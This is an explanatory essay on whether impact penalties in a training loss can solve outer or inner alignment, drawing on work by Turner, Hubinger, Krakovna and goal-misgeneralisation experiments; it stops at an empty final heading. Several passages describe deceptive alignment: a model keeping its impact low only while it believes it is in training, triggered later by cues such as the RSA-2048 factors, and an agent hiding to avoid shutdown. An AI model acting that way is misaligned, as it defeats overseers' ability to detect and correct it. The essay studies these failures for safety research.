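# Whether impact measures can solve outer or inner alignment when added to a training loss

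## What are impact measures, and what are outer and inner alignment?

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an AI system's actions change the world, or change what the system could achieve in it, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. AI safety researchers devised these measures to discourage side effects, which are changes the system causes that its task does not call for. The usual proposal is to multiply the measure by a weight and subtract the result, called the impact penalty, from the system's training reward. A system trained on this reduced reward should favour ways of doing its task that leave the rest of the world much as it was.

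Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that human values are complicated and hard to specify, whereas a general rule of thumb such as low impact may be easier to capture. She therefore described research on side effects as pursuing a "minimalistic value alignment". Her example was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts the Earth into them. She considers the loss of the Earth an extreme side effect. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, report the same hope in their review of the field but find that the idea becomes complicated as soon as anyone tries to formalise it.

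How much a penalty can help depends on why a system misbehaves. Its designers may have trained it on the wrong objective, which researchers call an outer alignment problem. Or they may have chosen a good objective and still produced a model that pursues a different one, which researchers call an inner alignment problem.

### How training shapes a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on the input and on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Designers choose a training loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. They also choose a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, to set the parameters automatically. The algorithm repeatedly runs the network, computes the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

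In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives rewards for them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Reward is the negative of a loss, so subtracting a penalty from the reward is the same as adding it to the loss. The specified reward is the one the designers wrote down, which may leave out things they care about.

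The loss acts on the model only through these adjustments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that once training ends, the model's behavior depends on its own workings and no longer on the loss. The paper distinguishes the purpose a system was shaped to serve from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer picked a shape that does so, but the cap has no goal of its own. A neural network may likewise have no goal, or it may run a search of its own, comparing possible plans and choosing those that score well by some internal criterion. That criterion is the model's learned objective, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. The learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, arrives at this objective, because models that use it do well in training.

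Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the objective the model learns matches the training objective.

### Outer alignment

A training objective is outer aligned if a system that fully optimised it would behave as its designers want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of failure. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and the quickest way is to knock over a vase of water in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

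A penalty for breaking the vase would not cover other damage the robot might do, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and listing every possible disruption may be impossible. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to the form of such objectives. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere. They class side effects among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so better training would not prevent them, because the robot that breaks the vase is already doing very well by the reward it has.

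Side effects are only one way an objective can be wrong. The same paper describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and switches off its own vision so that it won't find any. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. It is also a failure of outer alignment, but Amodei and colleagues proposed the impact penalty to prevent side effects such as the broken vase. The penalty would do little to stop the robot from switching off its vision, because doing so barely changes the office.

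### Inner alignment

A model is inner aligned if the goal it pursues matches the objective it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The designers want the agent to reach a door, so they give it a reward of 1 for reaching one and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward on every run, so the designers can't tell from the training record which goal the agent learned.

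If the agent now enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to a blue door, or it may go just as reliably to a red object. In the second case, it still navigates mazes well but pursues the wrong target. The designers would find no mistake in their reward function.

The two examples suggest a rough test, which is to ask whether the designers would be content with a system that perfectly maximised the reward as written. If they would not, as with the box and the vase, the fault is in the reward. The designers would be content in the red doors example, so the fault there is in what the model learned. A real system can have both faults at once, and it can also fail from incompetence, which is a separate problem. On the original definition, the inner problem arises only for models that search for ways to satisfy an internal objective, since a model that runs on a collection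 of habits has no objective that could differ from the loss.

In a worse kind of inner alignment failure, which Hubinger and his co-authors call deceptive alignment, a model with a different goal from the intended one behaves well in training because doing so serves its own goal. Hubinger gave an example on AXRP. A model is rewarded in training for reaching the end of a maze, where there is always a green arrow, and it learns the goal of reaching the arrow instead. Suppose it also learns that it is in training, and that training will change it if it heads for an arrow placed anywhere else. Its best plan for reaching arrows in the future is then to go to the end of the maze for now, and to go after arrows once nobody is correcting it.

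### The form of an impact penalty

The earliest version of the penalty discussed here is the "impact regularizer" of Amodei and colleagues, which would leave the agent free to act but give it a preference for ways of reaching its goal that change little else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

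total reward = specified reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

The deviation measures how far the current state of the world is from the baseline state. The designers choose the weight, a number that sets how heavily disturbance to everything else counts against progress on the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects often uses as its baseline the state the world would be in if the agent did nothing. Other baselines lead to different behaviour.

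Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The direct route earns a reward of 10 but breaks a vase, which has an impact of 4. A detour takes a little longer and earns 9, but breaks nothing and has an impact of 0. With a weight of 0.5, the direct route scores 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 0.1, the direct route scores 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. The two routes tie at a weight of 0.25, where both score 9.

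A weight that is too high can stop the agent from doing its task. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, in which the agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but making an omelette requires it. If the omelette earns a reward of 10 and breaking the eggs has an impact of 4, like breaking the vase, then with a weight of 0.5 the omelette scores 8 and standing idle scores 0, so the agent cooks. Only a weight above 2.5 would stop it, so a weight between 0.25 and 2.5 saves the vase and permits the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large its reward. The formula doesn't mark the broken eggs as an intended effect or the broken vase as a side effect, so the agent distinguishes them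 only by how much reward it would lose by avoiding each.

All of this takes the impact figure of 4 as given, but producing such a figure is the hard part. The simplest idea is to measure the distance between two descriptions of the world. Amodei and colleagues warn that the result may then depend heavily on how the world is described. For example, a spinning fan is unchanging under one description and constantly changing under another. Two later measures compare what the agent could go on to do, rather than comparing descriptions directly.

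### Relative reachability

The reachability of a state is a score for how easily the agent could get there. The score is 1 if the agent is already in that state and 0 if it can never get there. With discounting, the score falls from 1 toward 0 as the number of steps needed increases. Krakovna and colleagues show that a natural penalty, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, doesn't discourage further damage once the agent can no longer return. If the agent breaks a vase that was intact in the baseline state, the reachability of that state drops to 0, so the penalty reaches its maximum and doesn't increase if the agent breaks ninety-nine more.

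Relative reachability fixes this by considering all states instead of one. For each state, it measures how much less reachable that state is from the agent's current state than from the baseline state, counting any gain in reachability as zero. The measure is the average of these losses over all states, so each further broken vase raises the penalty by putting more states out of reach.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the point with an agent that must push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box down into a corner, it can never get the box out, so every state in which the box is elsewhere becomes unreachable. If it pushes the box to the right, it can later push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the starting state exactly. A penalty for failing to restore the starting state treats both moves the same, while relative reachability penalizes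 pushing the box into the corner more.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the comparison from states to goals. Their measure, attainable utility preservation or AUP, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that have no part in the task. The reward that the agent receives for action a in state s becomes

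R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Scale(s) ]

Term by term:

- R(s, a) is the specified reward for the task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. It describes what the agent could attain. The agent does not actually set off after goal i.
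- Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing at this step. The no-op, or "no operation", is the baseline.
- The vertical bars take the size of the difference and drop its sign, so that a gain in ability costs as much as a loss. The Σ adds up these sizes over all the auxiliary goals.
- Scale(s) is, in the main version, the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op), or in other words the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.
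- λ is the weight.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and that the agent could attain 5, 3 and 2 on them after a no-op. After breaking the vase, it could attain 1, 3 and 3, because the first goal requires the vase, the second doesn't involve it, and the third is easier with the vase out of the way. The absolute differences are 4, 0 and 1, which add up to 5. Dividing by the scale of 10 gives one half, so with λ at 0.5 the agent loses 0.25 of reward for breaking the vase.

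AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues have shutdown in mind. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it, and the agent could prevent this by hiding in the factory. Hiding would leave it better able to achieve almost any goal than being switched off would. AUP counts that gain as impact and penalizes it, while a measure that registers only losses, such as relative reachability, would let the agent hide without penalty.

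The formula also helps us interpret the size of λ. If reaching the task's goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals afterward. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then zero, so the sum of differences equals the scale and the fraction is exactly 1. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, and if λ exceeds 1, the agent does better by never finishing.

Relative reachability is a special case of the same idea. It uses one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and counts only losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals. AUP lets designers choose other goals. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random in their experiments, and the set need not include the reward that the designers should have written. They reason that the abilities to achieve different goals are linked, so damage to an expensive machine hinders many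 objectives, probably including the correct one.

### The origin of the debate

Turner and colleagues were addressing outer alignment. They describe reward design as a repeated process in which the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. The penalty is meant to keep correction possible, and they suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have specified the reward.

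Alex Turner, the first author, went further later in 2019 in *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated essays. He wrote that an impact measure might be the first proposed safeguard that could keep a very capable agent with an "imperfect objective" from doing great damage, without any assumptions about what that objective is. He contrasted it with value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. Value learning depends on assumptions that are hard to get right, and a safeguard should hold even when those assumptions are wrong. He was more hopeful about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, but asked what would happen if an agent's early actions left people unable to correct it.

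"Imperfect objective" can mean two things here. The designers may have written a bad reward, or training may have given the model a goal that differs from a good one. Evan Hubinger, first author on the paper on learned optimization, replied on 15 October 2019 and took Turner to be including the second case. He concluded that adding an impact measure to the training loss does little for inner alignment when the model's learned objective is not aligned with that loss. He thought the addition could help with outer alignment, but that the measure would have to capture nearly everything people might care about to solve the problem.

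## Why does a penalty in the loss not correct a model that has learned a different goal?

Hubinger put his argument about inner alignment into a single sentence, which leaves most of the steps to the reader. It has three premises:

- Designers normally use an impact measure by adding it to the training loss.
- The loss acts on the model only through training, which adjusts the model's parameters according to how the model behaves in the training episodes.
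- In an inner alignment failure, the model has learned a goal that differs from the training loss.

If all three hold, adding a penalty changes the goal the model should have, but does not by itself give the model that goal. Suppose designers add an impact penalty for the agent that learned to seek red things in mazes where every door was red, so that the objective becomes "reach a door without disturbing the maze". An agent that seeks red things and disturbs nothing still earns the full reward, because the doors are all still red. The penalty leaves the original error uncorrected, and the agent may also learn a mistaken idea of what counts as a disturbance.

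A penalty could make a model safe without correcting its goal if training instilled low impact more reliably than the intended goal. An agent that seeks red objects but reliably leaves everything else alone would be useless rather than dangerous, and Turner had hoped for a safeguard that works whatever the objective is. But training instils low impact and the intended goal in the same way, by trying to improve a single number that combines them.

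Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Hubinger's reply that most uses of impact measures so far do not help with inner alignment "because we simply add impact to the (outer) loss function".

The argument applies to any term that designers might add to a loss, not only to an impact penalty. Models clearly learn a great deal from their losses, so the argument can show only that a penalty does not guarantee an aligned model, not that it has no effect on what a model learns. Hubinger himself allowed in a footnote that a changed loss might happen to lead training to an aligned model.

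### Two models with the same loss

The robot that has to cross a room shows how a model can still learn a different goal despite the penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.5, breaking the vase lowers the direct route's score from 10 to 8, while the detour scores 9, so training favours the detour. If every training room has a vase on the direct route, training might produce a model that has learned to cross the room without breaking vases, or one that has learned to cross it without destroying options. The second goal is much closer to what an impact measure scores.

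Both models take the detour in every training episode and score 9 each time. The training loss is the negative of the average penalised reward:

loss = − average over training episodes of (specified reward − weight × impact)

Two models that take the same actions in the same episodes get the same value for every term in this average, so their losses are equal for any weight and any impact measure. Both models would stay at 9 if we doubled the weight or used a measure that perfectly captured everything people object to.

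If the direct route has a laptop on it instead of a vase, and breaking the laptop has an impact of 6, the direct route scores 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the detour still scores 9.

| Model | Vase on the direct route | Laptop on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids breaking vases | Takes the detour, scores 9 | Breaks the laptop, scores 7 |
| Avoids destroying options | Takes the detour, scores 9 | Takes the detour, scores 9 |

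The penalised reward ranks the two routes correctly in both rooms. The first model breaks the laptop anyway, because it acts on what it has learned and doesn't calculate the penalised reward before choosing a route. It still crosses the room as competently as before. Hubinger said on AXRP that he worries most about a model that stays capable in a new situation while pursuing a goal that only happened to fit the old one.

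The loss therefore does not determine which of the two models training will produce. Hubinger attributes the result to the inductive biases of the training process, which are its tendencies to produce some models rather than others when all of them fit the training episodes equally well.

Adding laptops to the training rooms would correct the first model, because it would break one, score 7 instead of 9, and be changed by training. But a model that has learned to avoid breaking only vases and laptops would still score the same as the model that avoids destroying options, even though the two would treat a violin differently. Each new kind of object eliminates some of the narrower rules and leaves others. Training can also fail to eliminate rules that are too broad. A model that has learned never to touch anything also takes every detour, but it would refuse to break eggs for an omelette.

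A network trained with a general impact measure receives only the scores for what happens in its training episodes, so its designers still have to think about which objects those episodes contain. This limits one of the main attractions of such measures. Turner told AXRP that designers who use AUP do not have to work boxes or vases into the penalty term, which is true of the formula. But to decide what to include in training, they still need the list of possible disruptions that Amodei and colleagues thought impossible to write into a reward.

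Designers could also keep training the robot while it works. In the same interview, Hubinger responds that each new situation still tests what the model has learned so far, and that further training can correct the model only after it has acted. That is good enough for many mistakes, but he is concerned with actions so harmful that no later correction can make up for them. Irreversible side effects pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since training corrects the robot only after it has broken the laptop. Turner and colleagues proposed the penalty because correction can come too late, and a penalty that works by correcting the model after it acts has the same weakness.

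The robot in the example doesn't need to have a goal in the strict sense. A network with only a habit of steering around vases would also fit the first row of the table. If it failed to carry what it had learned into new situations, that would be a failure to generalise under the original definition, not a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most networks of the time did not search for ways to satisfy an internal objective, but stressed that nobody could look inside them well enough to know. The penalty has the same weakness whether or not a network searches in this way.

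### A penalty that never applies in training

In the vase example the penalty has some effect, since without it both models would take the direct route. A penalty can also have no effect. Matthew Barnett, who has written several essays on impact measures and inner alignment, used the example of a program that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad between flags. A reader of his essay added a penalty to the example. The designers do not want the craft to land on astronauts, who wear blue suits, so they make the reward function subtract 10 whenever there is a blue pixel below the craft. The training environment contains no astronauts and nothing else that is blue, so the penalty never applies during training.

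The penalty is then zero at every step of every episode, so the penalised reward equals the original reward. Two training runs from the same random starting point, one with the penalty rule and one without it, would therefore make the same adjustments to the parameters and produce the same network. This would be true even if the rule subtracted 10 million instead of 10.

The rule is explicit in the reward function's code. But during training, the network receives only the function's values at the points that the network happens to visit, so the information about blue pixels is lost.

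A general impact measure is less exposed to this problem than a rule about one colour, because many ordinary events trigger it. But the problem remains for the worst side effects, which designers have good reason to keep out of training unless they can simulate them convincingly. A network may therefore never receive a penalty for anything much worse than a broken vase. Whether it treats a far larger disruption as the same kind of event then depends, again, on how it generalises.

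### A model that keeps its impact low for now

More varied training would help in both cases above. Designers could add laptops to the rooms and astronauts to the landing site, and each addition would make a model less likely to keep a narrow rule. More variety may not help with a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training only to protect a goal of its own.

Once the designers add an impact penalty, training would also change such a model for having a high impact, so its best plan is to take the detour. It scores 9, like the other two models, and it will also go around the laptop, the violin and anything else the designers put in its way, as long as it judges that it is still in training. Once it concludes that nobody will correct it any more, it no longer has a reason to keep its impact low.

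Designers could try adversarial training, in which they look for situations that make a model fail and then train on them. On AXRP, Hubinger said the model has the easier job, because the designers have to produce every situation that it might take as a sign that training is over, whereas the model only has to recognise one of them. He used an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had found the primes when Hubinger spoke, but anyone who is given them can check them with one multiplication. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes, and the designers could not test how it behaves after that because they could not produce the primes. Hubinger did not offer this as a realistic plan, but he thinks many less tidy facts about the world are also easier to check than to fake.

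AUP penalises an agent for making itself harder to switch off, but its formula covers only what the agent could attain in its environment. The training process that could alter a model's goal lies outside that environment. A model that walks around a vase to keep its parameters unchanged therefore protects its goal without gaining any power in the room.

A long record of low impact in training is therefore poor evidence against deceptive alignment. If an honest model and a deceptive one would both certainly produce the same record, the record should not change anyone's estimate of which one they have. Deceptive alignment does require much more of a model than learning a narrow rule about vases. The model needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode, an understanding that it is in training, and the ability to take both into account when planning.

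### Writing the penalty into the decision rule

The reader who proposed the rule about blue pixels also described a program that would obey it. The program generates possible actions, predicts what the screen would show after each one, and runs the prediction through the designers' reward function. If the result is negative, it shuts down. This program would avoid the astronaut even if it had never encountered one. The reader contrasted it with a system that can merely read the reward function's code, which would discover the rule, but obeying it might not be one of its goals.

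The robot could work in the same way. Before moving, it would calculate the specified reward minus the weighted impact for each route and take the route with the higher result. When it encountered its first laptop, it would compare 7 with 9 and take the detour. The robot would apply the penalty to every decision because the penalty is part of its decision rule, whereas a robot that was only trained with the penalty would use whatever decision rule it had learned.

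Much of the early work on impact measures assumed an agent of the first kind. Turner said on AXRP that his 2019 paper was based on a picture in which the designers give an AI a goal, and the AI computes a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and follows it. He introduced AUP in the 2018 post *Towards a new impact measure*, and in a later comment on it he asked what would happen if "the agent's own utility function" penalised it for seeking power. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, so a penalty in it is part of the agent's goal.

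Small experiments can hide the difference between training an agent on a penalised reward and having it calculate that reward directly. If the agent can visit every state of a simple world many times and store a separate value for every action in each state, both methods lead to the same choices. The choices can differ when the world is too large for this and a network has to extrapolate from the situations it has seen.

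A written-in penalty requires the robot to predict that the laptop would break and to estimate how much that would reduce what it could do afterwards. In any complicated environment, the robot would have to learn to make these predictions, and they could be wrong for unfamiliar objects. Wrong predictions are easier to deal with than a wrong goal, because the designers can compare a prediction with what actually happens, and an agent that pursues the penalised reward has an incentive to improve its predictions.

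The larger difficulty is that a neural network has no line of code where its designers could write the penalty. Training produces the network's goal, if it has one, along with everything else in its parameters. The same reader observed that if somebody could make a machine learning system that optimises any programmed reward function they chose, inner alignment would already be solved. An agent with a written-in penalty is such a system. The penalty therefore can't count as a solution to inner alignment, because designers can write one in only if they already control what the agent optimises.

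In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Barnett suggested building an explicit optimiser into the core of each model and letting gradient descent adjust only a limited set of parameters around it. The set would have to be small enough for people to see what the optimiser is aiming at, but large enough for training to find something useful. Designers could then add an impact penalty directly to the model's own objective. Barnett intended the penalty as a precaution during training and testing, when a model may be capable but not yet aligned, and did not propose keeping it in the finished system. He said he found it hard to imagine exactly how this would be done. The plan also depends on people being able to read a model's objective, and if they could do that, they could check for a wrong goal directly.

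### How much Turner and Hubinger disagreed

Most of the 2019 dispute over inner alignment comes from the difference between the two kinds of penalty. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner argued that a proposed safeguard shouldn't depend on first solving some other hard and obscure problem. With an impact measure, he wrote, "we have the math, and then we have the code". This is a reasonable claim about an agent that runs the code when it makes decisions, and it then doesn't matter much how the rest of the objective came to be wrong. But if a network only trains on the code's output, getting it to adopt the penalty as its own is another hard problem. Hubinger had such a network in mind. He considered that Turner might intend something else, such as checking a model's internal workings against an impact criterion, but noted that this would be quite different from the standard use.

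Turner soon stopped defending the stronger reading. When he finished the series, he gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists, and specified that he meant this for outer alignment. As a doctoral student he also wrote that he knew of no good account of how impact measurement would help significantly with inner alignment. By 2021 he was listing this among his reasons for being less hopeful about the approach, telling AXRP that it "doesn't engage with issues like inner alignment". Another reason was that even if a company could set a safe limit on its system's impact, it would be under pressure to raise the limit a little further than its rivals. None of this affects Hubinger's separate claim about outer alignment, which would be equally true or false for a written-in penalty.

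Turner's later work further supports the premise that the loss acts only through training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not generally come to value reward for its own sake. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the trash, go to it and put it away. The robot need not end up representing the reward at all. By the same reasoning, penalising a robot for breaking a vase weakens the computations that led it to hit the vase, and need not give the robot a concept of impact. Turner has since added a warning to part of his series on impact, where he had treated reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals.

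Critics have objected that his argument applies only to some learning methods. An agent that plans with an explicit model of the world and of the reward it will receive may well optimise that reward. Such an agent is similar to the robot with the written-in penalty, so the objection does not undermine the distinction between the two kinds of penalty.

Turner also later rejected the terms he and Hubinger had been using in their argument. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises the plan of capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting a model to care only about that. Turner holds that the loss does not have to mirror what people want, because its purpose is to shape the model. On this view, a mismatch between a model's goal and its loss is not in itself a failure. Designers who add an impact penalty should ask what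 the penalty trains into the model, which might be a dislike of broken vases or a more general caution.

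## Can a penalty still change which goal a model learns?

In a footnote to his 2019 argument, Hubinger allowed that a penalty might sometimes help with inner alignment. Training tends to produce a model that gradient descent can find easily. A penalty raises the loss of some models more than others, so the easiest model to find might become an aligned one. Hubinger was sceptical of relying on this because he thought it would be hard to know whether it would work.

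The penalty can favour the wanted goal only if training includes cases where a model with the unwanted goal incurs the penalty and a model with the wanted goal does not. Without such cases, the two models have the same loss, like the two robots that go around the vase. A penalty could still change the course of training and so produce a different model, but designers would have no reason to expect a better one.

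Suppose some of the red-door mazes where the agent learned to seek red things also contain small red ornaments. An agent that seeks red things picks them up on its way to the door, while an agent that seeks doors leaves them alone. Both earn the full reward of 1 for reaching the door. If picking up the ornaments has an impact of 0.4 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the first agent scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the second still scores 1, so training now favours the second agent.

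The size of this effect depends on how common the ornaments are. If one maze in a hundred contains them, the average difference between the two agents is only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Doubling the penalty's weight doubles that difference. Training might also find a third agent that seeks only red doors, never incurs the penalty, and would still ignore a blue door.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment is ambiguous between two goals. The paper applies this to honesty. If a fallible evaluator judges every training answer correctly, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts instead of learning to be honest. Impact measures are also fallible. If a measure's scores are accurate in every training episode, a model may learn to keep the score low instead of learning to avoid damage,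 and it would then not avoid damage that the measure misses.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed experimentally how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The layout varied from level to level, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

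When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and his co-authors call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The term is broader than Hubinger's inner misalignment because it doesn't require the agent to search for ways to satisfy an internal objective.

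Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that switched at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent may have collected most of its coins by running into them while moving right.

Even with the coin ruled out, the agent's goal might have been either to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions.

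The researchers then found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels, and that larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent went for the coin wherever it was.

The reward function stayed the same. In the original levels, an agent that ran right and an agent that pursued the coin both earned 10. In the altered levels, an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing, so training could favour the agent that pursued it.

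Subtracting 5 for reaching the end wall without the coin would have changed nothing in the original levels because, like the penalty for blue pixels, it would never have applied. It would have applied once the designers moved some coins, but the original reward would then have distinguished the two goals on its own. An impact penalty can help only where the specified reward scores both goals equally or favours the wrong one, and where the unwanted goal also leads to more disturbance, as with the red ornaments.

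Another experiment by the team shows how easily training can miss such cases. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. A penalty for taking keys the agent could not use would have had almost no effect in training, because there were enough chests for every key.

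### How many revealing episodes are enough?

The 2% figure from CoinRun does not carry over to other tasks. In one of the team's mazes, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

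*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few revealing episodes may not be enough to change which goal a model learns. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the unwanted goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the unwanted goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it scores 0 on every distinguishing level. Training rarely reaches the best possible average score, and if it stops within 0.01 of that score, it may produce this agent.

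In experiments with three simple maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, 1% was enough. In principle, a heavy impact penalty can partly make up for the rarity of such episodes, because it increases what the agent loses in each one. It also makes the agent less likely to do tasks that require some disturbance, like making an omelette.

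The same paper tests a way to find revealing episodes automatically. A second program selects training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program selects more of those levels. When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, every version of this method taught the agent to find the cheese in the corner game, where standard training had failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret would do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

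Designers could apply the method to a penalised reward, and the program would then look for rooms where the robot does avoidable damage. They would not have to think of every fragile object themselves if their simulator could produce those objects. A program that only selects among existing levels can't supply a kind that never occurs, but a version that also edits levels can, if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible scores badly. The method also requires the reward to be right in the unusual levels, so the impact measure would have to score a broken laptop correctly when one appeared. The method offers little protection against a model that behaves well whenever it judges that it is in training.

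### Judging a penalty by what the model learns from it

In CoinRun, the reward described the intended goal exactly, but the agent learned a different one. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that a loss does not have to describe the intended goal, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. His example is a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and begins by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not particularly want raised paws, but the treat makes the next step more likely.

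On this view, a crude impact measure would succeed if it made a model generally cautious, and even a perfect one would fail if the model learned only to avoid vases. Turner also thinks the early and middle parts of training matter most, because a sufficiently capable system could later prevent further training from changing it. A penalty would therefore have to affect the model's goal before the model gained that ability.

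In the essay, Turner no longer hopes to write a penalty that an agent could safely adopt as part of its goal. In a dialogue, an imagined defender of the older approach proposes a utility function that penalises an agent for holding more than a certain amount of power for over a year. Turner replies that he once hoped for something similar, and that he might as well have hoped to jump off a building and float. He still thinks it is better, other things being equal, to penalise an AI for doing bad things, because of what the penalty may train into it.

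The imagined defender reasonably replies that designers can control a reward function much better than they can control what a model learns from it, and that attempts to understand gradient descent in detail have a poor record too. Turner accepts the first point. He also concedes that a theory precise enough to predict which concepts end up driving a network's decisions probably won't arrive in time. But he expected easier discoveries along the way, and wrote that he would become more pessimistic if about a year passed without any that experiments had confirmed. He also argues that the older approach needs the same knowledge, since designers who want a model to adopt its loss as its goal must know how to train that goal into it.

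Turner's framing is the better guide to what a penalty does, but it does not resolve Hubinger's difficulty. Designers still have to predict how a network will behave in situations it has never encountered, and similar experiments can give opposite results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

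Their study does suggest that prediction is possible in simple settings. They trained agents to reach one object, or to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. They then tested the agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were new to them. A single ranking of objects for each agent predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When both goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change which objects the agent preferred after training.

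Brown and Young then built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It predicted well even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. They describe their mazes as a toy setting and say that a principled understanding of the general problem is still lacking. If larger networks behave similarly, a penalty added late in training may leave earlier preferences largely intact.

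### Penalties on change in the model

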